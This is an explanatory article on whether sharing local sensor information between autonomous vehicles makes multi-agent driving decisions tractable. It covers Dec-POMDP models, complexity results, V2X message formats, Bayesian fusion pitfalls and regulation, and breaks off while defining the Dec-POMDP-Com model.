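# Shared local information between autonomous vehicles and whether it makes multi-agent driving tractable

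## Why driving is hard when each vehicle sees only part of the scene

An autonomous vehicle detects its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging). These sensors mostly need a clear line of sight, so parked cars, buildings and other traffic hide part of the scene from any one vehicle. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 400 publications, reports that a vehicle that reasons only from its own viewpoint can miss hidden hazards, misread what others intend and react too late in dense traffic.

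The usual remedy for a vehicle's partial view is radio communication. Vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) links let cars exchange what their sensors have registered, and vehicle-to-everything (V2X) links extend the exchange to roadside units and pedestrians. These links clearly give a vehicle more information, but it is less clear that they make good decisions for a whole group of vehicles any easier to compute. Planning for several decision-makers with different partial views is one of the hardest standard problems in decision theory.

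### A van at a junction

Vehicle A approaches a junction where a parked van blocks A's view of the kerb. Vehicle B, which faces A and is waiting to turn across A's lane, can see behind the van, and so can vehicle C, which is stopped in the side road. The prior probability that a pedestrian is about to step out is 0.1.

The *state* is everything about the scene that affects what happens next, even if no vehicle can see it. It includes positions, speeds, and whether a pedestrian is about to cross. A *local observation* is what one vehicle's own sensors report about its part of the state. A's sensors report a van and an empty road, while B's may report a figure at the kerb. A *belief* is a probability distribution over states, based on the information a vehicle has stored. A's view of the van gives no information about the kerb, so A's belief that a pedestrian is about to cross stays at 0.1.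 A *policy* is a rule that specifies an action for every history of observations the vehicle might have.

Invented penalties of 1 for a needless stop and 10,000 for a collision show what A loses by not having B's view. If driving on carries a one-in-ten chance of a collision, its average penalty is 1,000, against less than 1 for braking, so A should brake every time and waste time on the nine stops in ten that are needless. At a kerb where someone steps out once in 100,000 passes, driving on has the lower average penalty (0.1 against roughly 1), so A should drive on, and will occasionally have a collision that B's view could have prevented.

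On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run across the street from behind a double-parked SUV, according to the notice of investigation from the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026). By Waymo's account, reported in Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (2026), the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact; the child had minor injuries. A car on the far side of the SUV might have had a clear view of the child sooner, but that would have helped only if it had sensors and a radio and its message had arrived in time.

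Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, give driving as an example of a partially observable multi-agent problem, since each car has only its own noisy camera stream and no access to what others have observed or done. They distinguish *common information*, the observations, actions and messages known to every vehicle in the group, from *private information*, which only one vehicle knows. A car's camera image is private until the car shares it. Broadcasting the image to the whole group makes it common.

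### Four models of the same junction

Decision theorists define a planning problem by listing its ingredients as a tuple. For one vehicle on its own the standard form is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP:

$$\langle S, \mathcal{A}, T, R, \Omega, O, h, b_0 \rangle$$

Here $S$ is the set of states and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions, such as "continue" and "brake". $T$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that earlier history doesn't change these probabilities. $R$ is the reward for an action in a state, high for a smooth passage and very low for a collision. $\Omega$ is the set of possible observations and $O$ the probability of each. The horizon $h$ is the number of decisions to plan for, and $b_0$ is the starting belief, which includes the 0.1. In this model A plans alone and treats B and C as moving parts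 of the environment. A's current belief sums up its whole past, so A can choose an action from that belief without keeping its history.

The decentralised version, the Dec-POMDP, describes a team with one shared goal whose members each act on their own observations:

$$\langle n, S, \{\mathcal{A}_i\}, T, R, \{\Omega_i\}, O, h, b_0 \rangle$$

There are now $n = 3$ vehicles, each with its own actions $\mathcal{A}_i$ and observations $\Omega_i$. The next state and the single reward $R$ depend on what all three do together. Engineers may compute the three policies jointly beforehand, but on the road each vehicle runs its own policy on its own data. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011) point out in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* that a belief based on every vehicle's observations can be defined, but no vehicle can compute it because none has the others' observations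 and actions. A vehicle therefore can't summarize its history in such a belief, as it could in a POMDP, and its policy must in general depend on the whole history.

If the vehicles share every observation and action at once and for free, the team becomes a multiagent POMDP, or MPOMDP:

$$\langle S, \mathcal{A}_1 \times \dots \times \mathcal{A}_n, T, R, \Omega_1 \times \dots \times \Omega_n, O, h, b_0 \rangle$$

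This is the single-vehicle tuple with joint actions and joint observations in place of individual ones. One planner receives all three camera feeds and picks, for instance, "A brakes, B waits, C waits". Asmar and Kochenderfer (2024) note in *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* that methods built for POMDPs then apply directly. The problem is still only *partially* observable, because a post may look like a person in B's camera feed, and no sensor at the junction detects whether a person means to cross.

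The fourth model drops the shared goal. In a partially observable stochastic game, or POSG, a separate reward $R_i$ for each vehicle replaces the common $R$:

$$\langle n, S, \{\mathcal{A}_i\}, T, \{R_i\}, \{\Omega_i\}, O, h, b_0 \rangle$$

Vehicle A's owner wants to get through quickly, and vehicle B's owner wants to make the turn. There may be no joint policy that is best for everyone, so planners usually look for an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no vehicle gains by changing only its own. Liu and Zhang treat the POSG as the general case. It becomes a Dec-POMDP when all vehicles have the same reward, and a POMDP when they also have no private information.

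### What B saw, and what B expects of A

Suppose vehicle A sees that vehicle B has stopped. B may have seen a pedestrian, or it may be giving way to A. To judge which is more likely, A needs a model of how B makes decisions. B's best choice depends on whether A is about to brake, which depends on whether A believes there is a pedestrian at the kerb. B therefore has to estimate what A has seen, A has to estimate B's estimate, and so on without end.

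One family of models, the interactive POMDP, represents these nested beliefs explicitly. Seuken and Zilberstein (2005), in *Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents*, explain that if the nesting is unlimited, the best action can be computed only in the limit. Stopping the nesting at some depth lets the computation finish, but a vehicle that reasons to that depth can mispredict one that reasons deeper.

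A Dec-POMDP avoids the regress by fixing all the policies together in advance. A then knows B's policy and needs to consider only which observations B may have made. For each belief B might have held one step ago, Asmar and Kochenderfer count the beliefs it might hold now by multiplying the number of observations B could have made by the number of combinations of actions that A does not know about. With two observations and two actions per vehicle, and the actions of B and C unknown to A, that is $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$. After $\ell$ steps there are $8^{\ell}$ possibilities, or 32,768 after five. If A can tell what B and C did from their movements, the factor drops to 2, but twenty steps still leave more than a million possibilities.

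The number of policies grows faster still. A vehicle with two actions and two observations has one decision to fix at the first step and two at the second (one for each thing it might have observed in between). Three decisions with two options each make $2^3 = 8$ policies, the small case that Karabulut and Braun (2026), in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, use as their illustration. In general the count for $n$ vehicles is

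$$|\mathcal{A}_i|^{\,n(|\Omega_i|^h - 1)/(|\Omega_i| - 1)}$$

with the horizon in an exponent that is itself inside an exponent.

| Steps planned | Decisions to fix per vehicle | Policies for one vehicle | Joint policies for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 512 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 2,097,152 |
| 5 | 31 | about 2 × 10⁹ | about 10²⁸ |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ | about 7 × 10⁹²³ |

At two decisions a second, ten steps are five seconds of driving. Nobody lists all these policies in practice, and a single vehicle is much easier to plan for even though it has as many policies as the third column shows. A planner for a single vehicle can work out the best action for each history separately. Private information removes this main shortcut for a team. A must act identically in every situation that looks the same to A, whether or not B has seen a pedestrian. A's choice has to be a compromise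 across all those situations, and its quality depends on the rules that B and C follow.

Vehicles can agree on a plan and still act badly if they haven't shared what they've seen. *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* (Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman, 2025) gives the example of two robots searching for fire. Each has checked its own square and found it almost certainly free of fire, but hasn't told the other. Each is therefore still unsure about the other's square, and both choose the same plan, which is to swap places. If they shared their observations, they would know that both squares are almost certainly free of fire and that a third is still uncertain, and the best plan would send both robots there.

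### P, NP, PSPACE and NEXP

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the worst-case computation grows with $m$, the length of the problem's description. It works with yes-or-no questions, so for planning we ask whether there is a policy with an expected reward of at least $K$.

The class P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of $m$. NP contains the questions for which an algorithm can check a yes answer in polynomial time, given the right evidence. One example is "Can these forty vehicles clear the junction within two minutes?" A workable timetable may be hard to find, but a proposed one can be checked in polynomial time.

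PSPACE contains the problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. Because a computer can reuse memory, solving them may still take exponentially many steps. Planning for a single POMDP over a limited horizon is in PSPACE because the planner can explore the tree of possible futures one branch at a time, erasing each branch after computing its value.

NEXP, short for nondeterministic exponential time, is like NP except that the evidence may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. For a Dec-POMDP, the evidence is the joint policy, which has an entry for every history each vehicle might have. *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014) explains that, in the worst case, the search takes exponential time even for a solver that always makes good choices.

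Each class contains the ones before it. No one knows whether P differs from NP, or even from PSPACE, but P has been proved to differ from NEXP. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it efficiently, which makes it as hard as any problem in the class. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013), first presented in 2000, proves that the general Dec-POMDP with a limited horizon is NEXP-complete for two or more vehicles.

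### Three things "tractable" can mean

Complexity classes here describe how hard it is to compute, before the vehicles set off, a policy that covers every history that could arise. The problem is tractable in this sense if it can be solved in time polynomial in its size.

A vehicle at a junction needs only one acceptable action for its current situation, chosen before the situation changes, perhaps within a tenth of a second. A planner can compute this on the road without writing out a full policy. Tractability in this practical sense differs from tractability in the formal sense. A problem that is very hard in the worst case may be easy in everyday instances, and an algorithm whose running time grows like the sixth power of the input size is polynomial but may be too slow for traffic.

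The problem also grows with the number of vehicles. If each vehicle has two actions, three vehicles have 8 joint actions and thirty have more than a billion. Karabulut and Braun distinguish three quantities that all grow exponentially with the number of agents in the general case: the size of the model's tables, the computation needed to evaluate one joint policy, and the number of joint policies. Slowing the growth of one does not necessarily slow the others. An earlier method that they set out to repair made the first two polynomial, but the number of policies exploded.

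### The argument for sharing

The case that a channel for private beliefs turns an intractable group problem into a solvable one rests on five premises.

1. **Multi-vehicle driving is hard largely because information is private.** The contrast between the POMDP and the Dec-POMDP supports this, and *When to Communicate* (2026) traces the value of communication to the same source, the different beliefs of agents that observe different parts of the scene. "Largely" matters, because pedestrians remain unpredictable however many cameras are pointed at them.

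2. **A channel can carry the relevant private beliefs.** B has to get the right content to A in time, over a link with limited capacity. Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman consider the constant, complete exchange that an MPOMDP assumes to be prohibitive in practice, so the premise probably depends on whether a well-chosen part of the information is enough.

3. **Once they are shared, the group faces a single-agent problem.** This holds by definition in the MPOMDP, where sharing is total and the goal is common. It does not follow if B keeps something back, or if A and B want different things.

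4. **That problem can be solved at the scale of traffic.** A single-agent problem may still be a very large one, since the pooled planner inherits every joint action and joint observation. The premise could be true for one decision on the road and false for a complete policy computed in advance, or true for three vehicles and false for thirty.

5. **The reports can be relied on.** If B's message about an empty kerb is mistaken or forged, A may drive on where its own belief of 0.1 would have made it brake.

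## What vehicles tell each other and how a receiver updates its belief

The argument for sharing depends on a channel that can carry the relevant private beliefs (premise 2). But connected vehicles mostly broadcast their own position and speed, which gives A no information about the kerb behind the van. Richer messages use more radio capacity, and A needs a sound rule for combining them with the information it already has.

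### Positions and detected objects

Vehicles in the United States describe their own motion in the basic safety message (BSM), which the engineering society SAE International defines in its standard J2735. A BSM contains the vehicle's position, speed, heading, acceleration, brake status and size, plus a time stamp and a temporary identifier. Vehicles send it ten times a second. The core takes up about 40 bytes, and the digital signature and certificate bring a typical message to around 300 bytes.

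The European counterpart, the cooperative awareness message (CAM), has similar content but a variable rate. A vehicle sends a new CAM when it has moved 4 metres, turned by 4 degrees or changed speed by half a metre per second, with a minimum of one and a maximum of ten a second. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h therefore sends three or four a second, while B, which is standing still, sends one.

These broadcasts reach several hundred metres in the open. Buildings and lorries shorten the range because radio waves at 5.9 GHz bend poorly around obstacles, but messages often get around corners that block a camera's view.

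BSMs or CAMs from B and C would give A their positions but no information about the pedestrian, who sends nothing. TRAI's *Consultation Paper on the Regulatory Framework for Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Communication* (2026), from India's telecom regulator, describes vehicle-to-pedestrian links that could provide that information, but only for people who carry a compatible device. It also lists warnings that vehicles send after specific events, such as an automatic broadcast when a driver loses control in a skid, but these are also about the sender.

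To tell A about the pedestrian, B needs a message about things other than itself. Europe has the collective perception message (CPM) for this, and SAE's J3224 standard defines a similar sensor data sharing message. Both list the objects the sender's sensors have detected, with a position, speed, type and measure of uncertainty for each. Each object takes a few dozen bytes, so the whole message runs from a few hundred bytes to somewhat over a thousand. The sender transmits up to ten messages a second.

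If vehicle B sends vehicle A an empty list of detected objects, B may have had a clear view of the kerb and found no one there, or a passing lorry may have blocked B's view. The Collective Perception Message (CPM) therefore has fields for the area that the sender's sensors cover. Without them, A cannot treat a list with no pedestrians as evidence that the kerb is empty.

### Early, intermediate and late fusion

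A can merge B's data with its own at different stages of processing, and Hu and colleagues organise their review of collaborative perception by these stages. In *late fusion*, each vehicle runs its own detector and sends the list of objects it finds, as in a CPM. This uses little capacity and works between different makes of car, since "pedestrian at this position" means the same whatever sensor detected it.

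Late fusion loses weak evidence. Suppose the pedestrian is half hidden, and B's image is only three times as likely if someone is there as if no one is. B's detector may need stronger evidence before it lists an object. If C has an equally weak view from another angle, C lists nothing either, and A receives no evidence of the pedestrian from either vehicle. If the errors in the two images are independent, the images together are nine times as likely with a pedestrian as without, and combining them would raise A's belief from 0.1 to 0.5.

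*Early fusion* avoids this by sending the raw sensor data. A lidar that records 130,000 points per sweep, at 16 bytes a point, produces about 2 megabytes per sweep, or 166 megabits a second at ten sweeps a second. A gets everything B's lidar recorded, but has to align it precisely with its own data and process roughly twice as much data.

With *intermediate fusion*, B sends features, which are numbers its neural network computes on the way to a detection. They are typically arranged in a grid laid over the road, with a list of numbers for each cell. A grid of 200 by 200 cells with 64 four-byte numbers per cell takes 10 megabytes, five times as much as the lidar sweep. B can shrink this to 26 kilobytes by sending only 400 of the 40,000 cells, those most likely to contain an object, and rounding each number to one byte. Hu and colleagues place work on selective sharing in 2022 to 2024 and include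 Where2comm, a system of this kind, among its milestones.

Intermediate fusion can preserve the weak evidence from B and C if B's selection includes the right cells. However, A's network can't use B's features unless the makers have trained the two networks to match or built a translator between them.

### Beliefs and intended manoeuvres

Sensor data describe what B has observed recently. B's belief also reflects earlier observations and how B expects the scene to change. No widely used standard has a message for a full belief, partly because such a message would be large. With 20 places where a pedestrian might be about to step out, a complete belief needs a probability for each of the $2^{20}$ combinations, which takes about 4 megabytes at four bytes per probability.

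B could instead send one probability per place, which takes 80 bytes but discards the correlations between places. Suppose B detects one child running behind a row of two vans but can't determine which one the child is behind. B assigns a probability of 0.5 to each van and zero to both at once. If A receives only the two 0.5 figures and treats them as independent, it will calculate a 0.25 probability of two children and a 0.25 probability of none.

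B's intentions are a different kind of private information, because no sensor on another vehicle can measure them. SAE's J3186 standard covers messages for sharing and coordinating manoeuvres, and European standards bodies have worked on an equivalent. B can send a planned path of 50 points in a few hundred bytes. The path doesn't include B's reasons, so A still can't tell why B is waiting. B's plan can also change as soon as B observes something new, so A should treat the path as a forecast.

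The sizes below for position and object messages are typical values, and the others come from the examples above or from similar arithmetic. Every message has the range of the radio, but an object list or a sensor frame also covers anything the sender's sensors can reach beyond that range.

| Content | Size | Data rate at ten a second | What the receiver loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own position and speed | about 300 bytes | 24 kbit/s | everything around the sender |
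| Intended path | about 500 bytes with signature | 40 kbit/s | the reasons for the plan |
| Detected objects | 300 to 1,400 bytes | 24 to 112 kbit/s | evidence too weak for a detection |
| One probability for each of 20 places | 80 bytes before signature | 6 kbit/s | connections between places |
| Selected features | 26 kilobytes | 2 Mbit/s | the cells left out |
| Raw lidar sweep | 2 megabytes | 166 Mbit/s | none of the lidar data |
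| Full belief over 20 places | 4 megabytes | 336 Mbit/s | the observations behind it |
| All features | 10 megabytes | 819 Mbit/s | detail the network has discarded |

The older Wi-Fi-based vehicle radio carries at most 27 Mbit/s on a 10 MHz channel, which all vehicles in range share. That is easily enough for object lists and enough for selected features from a few vehicles, but too little for raw sweeps from even one. Premise 2 is therefore plausible for a short list of facts that matter to A, but false for the complete exchange that an MPOMDP assumes. To choose those facts, B has to work out what matters to A without knowing everything A knows.

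### How a report changes a belief

A combines a message with its earlier belief by Bayes' theorem. If $b(s)$ is A's belief in state $s$ before message $m$ arrives, its belief afterwards is

$$b'(s) = \frac{P(m \mid s)\, b(s)}{\sum_{s'} P(m \mid s')\, b(s')}$$

The term $P(m \mid s)$, the *likelihood*, is the probability of that message if the state is $s$. Suppose B's sensor detects a pedestrian with probability 0.9 if there is one and 0.05 if there isn't, and B reports a detection. If A's prior probability of a pedestrian is 0.1, a correct detection has probability $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ and a false alarm has probability $0.05 \times 0.9 = 0.045$. A's new probability of a pedestrian is $0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045)$, or about 0.67.

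The arithmetic is simpler in odds, the probability that there is a pedestrian divided by the probability that there isn't. A starts with odds of 1 to 9. A detection multiplies them by the *likelihood ratio*, $0.9 / 0.05 = 18$, which gives 2 to 1. If C has its own view and an equally good sensor, a detection from C multiplies the odds by 18 again, to 36 to 1, which is a belief of 0.97. If B instead reports a clear view of an empty kerb, the ratio is $0.1 / 0.95$, and A's belief falls from 0.1 to about 0.012.

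Whether the new belief changes what A should do depends on the penalties. Under the earlier penalties of 1 and 10,000, A should brake whenever its belief is above roughly 0.0001. At the van, A should still brake after a clear report from B, because its belief of 0.012 is far above that threshold. Driving on would have the lower average penalty only after four independent clear reports. At the quiet kerb, where someone steps out once in 100,000 passes, a single detection from B raises A's belief to 0.00018, which is very small but still above the threshold, so A should brake.

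Independence is hard to achieve. B's camera may take four pictures in less than half a second, but whatever hid the pedestrian in the first probably hides them in the rest, so four frames that show no pedestrian are much weaker evidence than four such reports from different viewpoints. Two vehicles can also make the same mistake. In the extreme case, every false alarm comes from a post that looks like a person to both B and C. Once B has reported a detection, C would report one with probability 0.9 if there is a pedestrian and with certainty if there is only the post. C's detection should therefore lower A's belief that there is a pedestrian from 0.67 to 0.64, but A would raise it to 0.97 if it assumed the reports were independent.

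### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose C can't see the kerb and only passes on B's detection. A now has two messages about one observation, so its belief should stay at 0.67. If A treats C's message as new evidence, its belief wrongly rises to 0.97. If it counts the same detection a third time, perhaps after receiving it through a roadside unit, its belief rises to 0.998. B's sensor raises a false alarm one time in twenty when the kerb is empty, and counting that false alarm repeatedly can leave a whole group of vehicles almost certain of a pedestrian who doesn't exist.

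A different error appears when vehicles exchange their conclusions. Let B and C each make an independent detection, update from the same prior of 0.1 and send A their posterior beliefs of 0.67. A naive receiver multiplies the two posteriors with its own prior and rescales the result:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.67 \times 0.67}{0.1 \times 0.67 \times 0.67 + 0.9 \times 0.33 \times 0.33} \approx 0.31$$

The correct probability is 0.97. B's 0.67 already includes the prior of 0.1, and so does C's, so A has counted the prior three times. Because the prior was low, A's estimate that someone is there is lower after two detections than it would be after one. With a high prior, the same mistake would make A's estimate too high.

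The cleanest remedy is for B and C to send likelihoods instead of posteriors. B reports either the likelihood ratio, 18, or the two likelihoods, 0.9 and 0.05, and A multiplies its own odds by the ratio. A then counts its prior only once, and that prior need not match B's. If B and C have already sent posteriors and everyone knows that they started with the same prior, A can divide that prior out. Dividing B's posterior odds of 2 by the prior odds of 1/9 recovers the ratio of 18.

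Sending likelihoods doesn't solve the relay problem, because C can forward a likelihood as easily as a belief. Each observation also needs a tag that identifies the sensor and the time, so that A can discard copies. Tags work well for single detections but become awkward when a vehicle has combined dozens of observations into one position estimate, because the list of tags grows and A can't remove a single observation from the estimate. A stricter alternative is for vehicles to broadcast only what their own sensors have measured, but then the information doesn't reach vehicles outside the original sender's range.

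When the overlap between two estimates is unknown, engineers use *covariance intersection*, a method that Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced in 1997. It applies to estimates such as a position $x$ with a covariance matrix $P$, which describes the size and direction of the likely error. A combines the estimates from B and C as

$$P^{-1} = \omega P_B^{-1} + (1-\omega) P_C^{-1}, \qquad P^{-1}x = \omega P_B^{-1}x_B + (1-\omega) P_C^{-1}x_C$$

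with a weight $\omega$ between 0 and 1. The formula for independent estimates is the same without the weights. Because the weights add up to one, the same evidence can't count twice. If B and C stated their own uncertainty honestly, the result never understates the error, whatever the overlap.

Suppose B locates the pedestrian to within 0.5 metres along the street but only 2 metres across it, and C, viewing from the side, does the reverse. Covariance intersection with equal weights gives an error of 0.69 metres in both directions. The ordinary formula would have given 0.49 if B's and C's errors were independent, but A gives up that extra precision in case they are correlated. For probabilities, the corresponding method takes a weighted geometric mean of the two posteriors and rescales it. Two beliefs of 0.67 then give 0.67, which is right if C was relaying and much too low if C made its own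 detection. A should therefore use this method only for messages whose origin it can't trace.

### Reports that arrive late or in the wrong place

B's report describes the scene at the moment of measurement, but A receives it later because detection, encoding, waiting for a free moment on the channel and decoding all take time. A car at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres in 0.3 seconds, so a report that old misplaces the car by that distance. A can correct for steady motion by using the time stamp and the reported speed to move the object forward. This extrapolation is less reliable for pedestrians, who are slower but start, stop and turn more abruptly.

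The correction depends on A's and B's clocks agreeing. Satellite signals normally keep them close, but if B's clock is off by 50 milliseconds, an oncoming car with a speed of 100 km/h relative to A appears 1.4 metres from its true position. A can't detect this error from B's time stamps, because they contain the same clock error.

Old reports also lose their value as evidence. Between messages A has to update its belief with the transition probabilities $T$ to allow for changes in the scene:

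$$b'(s') = \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

Suppose that each second, a person who was about to cross has a 0.27 chance of having crossed or walked away, and there is a 0.03 chance that someone new is about to cross. These invented rates keep the long-run probability that someone is about to cross at 0.1. A's belief of 0.67 then falls to 0.50 after one second without news and 0.38 after two. If A kept using 0.67, it would be acting on information that may be out of date.

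Position errors matter because B measures the pedestrian relative to itself, and A needs both vehicles' positions and headings to convert that measurement into its own frame of reference. If B's estimate of its own position is a metre off, every object it reports is also a metre off. A one-degree error in B's heading shifts the reported position of an object 50 metres from B by almost 0.9 metres. Near a kerb, an error that size can make a pedestrian on the pavement appear to be in the road.

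Such errors also make it harder for A to match the objects B reports with those A detects itself. Suppose A's camera now detects the pedestrian, but B's report places the same person 2 metres to the left. A may count two pedestrians. If A accepts looser matches to avoid this, it may treat a parent and a child as one person. Either mistake happens before A applies Bayes' theorem, so even a perfect update rule can't undo it. The message should therefore state B's uncertainty about its own position, so that A can increase its uncertainty about the pedestrian's position accordingly.

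### When the beliefs no longer agree

Hu and colleagues observe that in many current systems, vehicles exchange messages to refine their own local pictures of the world. When messages are lost or delayed, those pictures will differ, which can be dangerous even if each one is reasonable.

In the quiet kerb example, A and B have agreed that A continues and B waits if the probability of a pedestrian is below 1 in 10,000, and that otherwise A stops and B uses the gap to turn. B detects a figure and its belief rises to 1.8 in 10,000, but its message to A gets lost, so A's belief is still 1 in 100,000. B therefore selects the joint action "A stops, B turns", while A selects "A continues, B waits". A continues and B turns, so both enter the junction, although neither has received false information or broken the agreement.

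An acknowledgement from A would help B but doesn't remove the problem. If B turns only after an acknowledgement, A can't tell whether the acknowledgement arrived, and a confirmation from B could also be lost. A classic result shows that over an unreliable channel, no finite number of acknowledgements makes the message common information in the strict sense, where each vehicle knows that the other knows, and so on indefinitely. A practical rule makes B's turn safe whether or not the last message arrived, for example by letting B start only once its sensors detect that A is slowing down.

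Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman formalize this kind of disagreement by separating two easily confused requirements. *Action consistency* means that all agents select the same joint action. *Optimal action consistency* means that they also select the best one given all their observations combined. The two robots that swap places in the search for fire meet the first requirement but not the second.

Their method has each agent reason about the data it hasn't received. The agent lists what the other might have observed, works out which joint action would be best in each case if all the data were pooled, and adds up the probabilities of the cases to get the probability that each joint action is best. If one action is best in every case, the agent can select it with certainty and without any message. Otherwise, it selects the action most likely to be best if that probability is high enough, and asks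 for communication if not.

At the quiet kerb, the chance that B's sensor has registered a detection is about 0.05, nearly all of it from false alarms. A therefore calculates that "A continues, B waits" is the best joint action with probability 0.95. A drives on if it requires a confidence of 0.9, but must ask B if it requires 0.99. When B does have a detection, however, B can determine that "A stops, B turns" is best, since A's view contains nothing about the kerb that could change this. The two would again act on different plans, each justified by the information that vehicle has. The method therefore has a second step, in which each agent also simulates the other's calculation and checks that it leads to the same choice.

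The guarantees depend on assumptions that are hard to meet in road traffic. Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman develop the method for two agents and assume that shared data arrive instantly and without noise. Their standard of comparison is an open-loop planner, which fixes a sequence of actions in advance and doesn't adapt the later ones to what the agents observe on the way. An MPOMDP policy can adapt them, so matching the open-loop planner doesn't guarantee the full benefit of sharing. Still, the method shows that vehicles can sometimes coordinate without equal beliefs, as long as the remaining differences wouldn't change the joint action. This weakens the requirement in premise 2, because the channel has to carry only the differences that would change that action.

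### What is on the road in late 2026

India is preparing to require V2V units in new vehicles. On 10 June 2026 the Department of Telecommunications (2026) exempted on-board units in the 5,875–5,905 MHz band from licensing. This applies only to cellular V2X (C-V2X), a radio technology based on mobile-phone standards that can also connect vehicles directly, without a network. The exemption caps radiated power at 33 dBm, about 2 watts, and gives users no protection from interference.

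In August the road transport ministry followed with a draft rule to phase in V2V units (IANS, *Centre proposes smart safety system for vehicles to prevent collisions*, 2026). From 1 October 2027, vehicles whose makers choose to fit the units would have to meet a new standard, AIS-230. A year later, the units would become mandatory for two-wheelers as well as cars and commercial vehicles, according to Autocar India's *MoRTH proposes mandatory V2V communication systems from October 2028*.

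The timetable has already moved. In January, Dhaka (2026) reported that the minister, Nitin Gadkari, planned a mandate by the end of 2026. In late August, the industry association 5GAA (2026) pointed out that AIS-230 was still unfinished and asked for separate dates for different classes of vehicle. Autocar India gives the draft's band as 5,875 to 5,925 MHz, which extends 20 MHz above the limit of the June exemption. According to TRAI, the telecom department had earlier agreed in principle to reserve that upper 20 MHz for future uses. TRAI is still working out how to license roadside units.

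The United States regulates the radio but does not require vehicles to have one. Its road-safety regulator proposed a V2V mandate in 2017 and withdrew the proposal in 2023. In 1999 the communications regulator, the FCC, had set aside 75 MHz for dedicated short-range communications (DSRC), an older technology based on Wi-Fi. Twenty years later, as TRAI recounts, almost no one had deployed it, and in 2020 the FCC kept only the upper 30 MHz for transport and chose C-V2X to replace DSRC. The final rules from the FCC (2024) took effect on 11 February 2025 and end existing DSRC licences by 14 December 2026. In *FCC Releases Second 5.9GHZ Report and Order* (2024), ITS America welcomed the rules because road agencies and companies could now deploy C-V2X without temporary waivers.

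The European Union also leaves the decision to manufacturers and has not picked a technology. TRAI notes that both C-V2X and ITS-G5, the European relative of DSRC, may use the band without individual licences. A car with only one of these radios can't decode messages from a car with only the other. A 2023 directive provides a legal basis for a common European system of security credentials, which receivers need to check signatures.

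Volvo's cars share warnings over the mobile network rather than by direct radio. When a Volvo's wheels slip or its driver switches on the hazard lights, the car notifies Volvo's servers, which warn other connected Volvos nearby. Volvo introduced the service in Sweden and Norway in 2016 and extended it across Europe in 2019. It works well for hazards that last for minutes, such as ice around the next bend, but is poorly suited to those that change within seconds, such as a child stepping out from behind a van.

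Even a mandate takes years to have much effect, because it applies only to new vehicles and a message needs both a sender and a receiver. If one vehicle in ten has a unit and ownership is random, the chance that A has one and that B or C does too is 1.9 per cent. At one in two, it is 37.5 per cent. To inform A about the pedestrian, B's unit must also send data on the objects B detects. If it broadcasts only B's position and speed, A's belief about the kerb stays at 0.1.

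## Messages as extra actions

A planner can include the choice of messages in a vehicle's policy instead of having the vehicle broadcast by fixed rules. It adds a list of possible messages to B's driving actions, subtracts a penalty from the reward for each message sent, and searches for the combination of driving and sending with the highest expected reward. B then reports on the kerb only if the report is expected to improve the group's driving by more than the penalty.

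### Driving and sending in one policy

A *communication action* is a decision about what to send, including the decision to send nothing. Pairing it with a driving action gives an *augmented action*. If $\mathcal{A}_i$ is a vehicle's set of driving actions and $\Sigma_i$ its set of messages, its augmented set is

$$\mathcal{A}_i^{+} = \mathcal{A}_i \times \Sigma_i$$

B has two driving actions, "continue" and "brake", and three messages, "pedestrian", "clear" and silence, which combine into six augmented actions. Three such vehicles have 216 joint actions, compared with 8 without messages.

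Spaan, Gordon and Vlassis (2006) build their model this way in *Decentralized Planning under Uncertainty for Teams of Communicating Agents*. They also extend each observation to include any messages from teammates along with the sensor readings. A message sent in one step arrives with the next step's observation. At two decisions a second, the delay is half a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres.

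Other models avoid the delay by splitting each step in two, first communicating and then driving:

1. Each vehicle makes an observation and updates its belief.
2. It chooses a communication action on the basis of that belief.
3. It updates its belief again with the messages it receives.
4. It chooses a driving action on the basis of the newer belief.

Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, first published in 2002, use this cycle and keep the beliefs before and after communication formally separate. Their reward has two parts:

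$$R(s, a, \sigma) = R_A(s, a) + R_\Sigma(s, \sigma), \qquad R_\Sigma(s, \sigma) \le 0$$

The first part depends on the state $s$ and the joint driving action $a$, and the second is the cost of the joint message $\sigma$. Sending a message earns no reward itself, so its only benefit is better driving afterwards.

Pynadath and Tambe prove that a team can't do better than to report every observation at every step if messages carry no penalty, arrive at once and contain no errors. Under full reporting, A has B's observations. For any other scheme, including one in which B stays silent or misreports, A can therefore compute what B would have sent and act as it would have under that scheme. Full reporting thus earns the team at least as much reward. The proof assumes that the agents share a goal, and it doesn't account for the time A spends processing the reports.

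### Dec-POMDPs with a price on messages

The standard model for messages that do cost something is the Dec-POMDP-Com, described by Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, a paper from 2004. They define it for two agents. For $n$ vehicles it is the Dec-POMDP with two extra ingredients:

$$\langle n, S, \{\mathcal{A}_i\}, \Sigma, C_\Sigma, T, R, \{\Omega_i\}, O, h, b_0 \rangle$$

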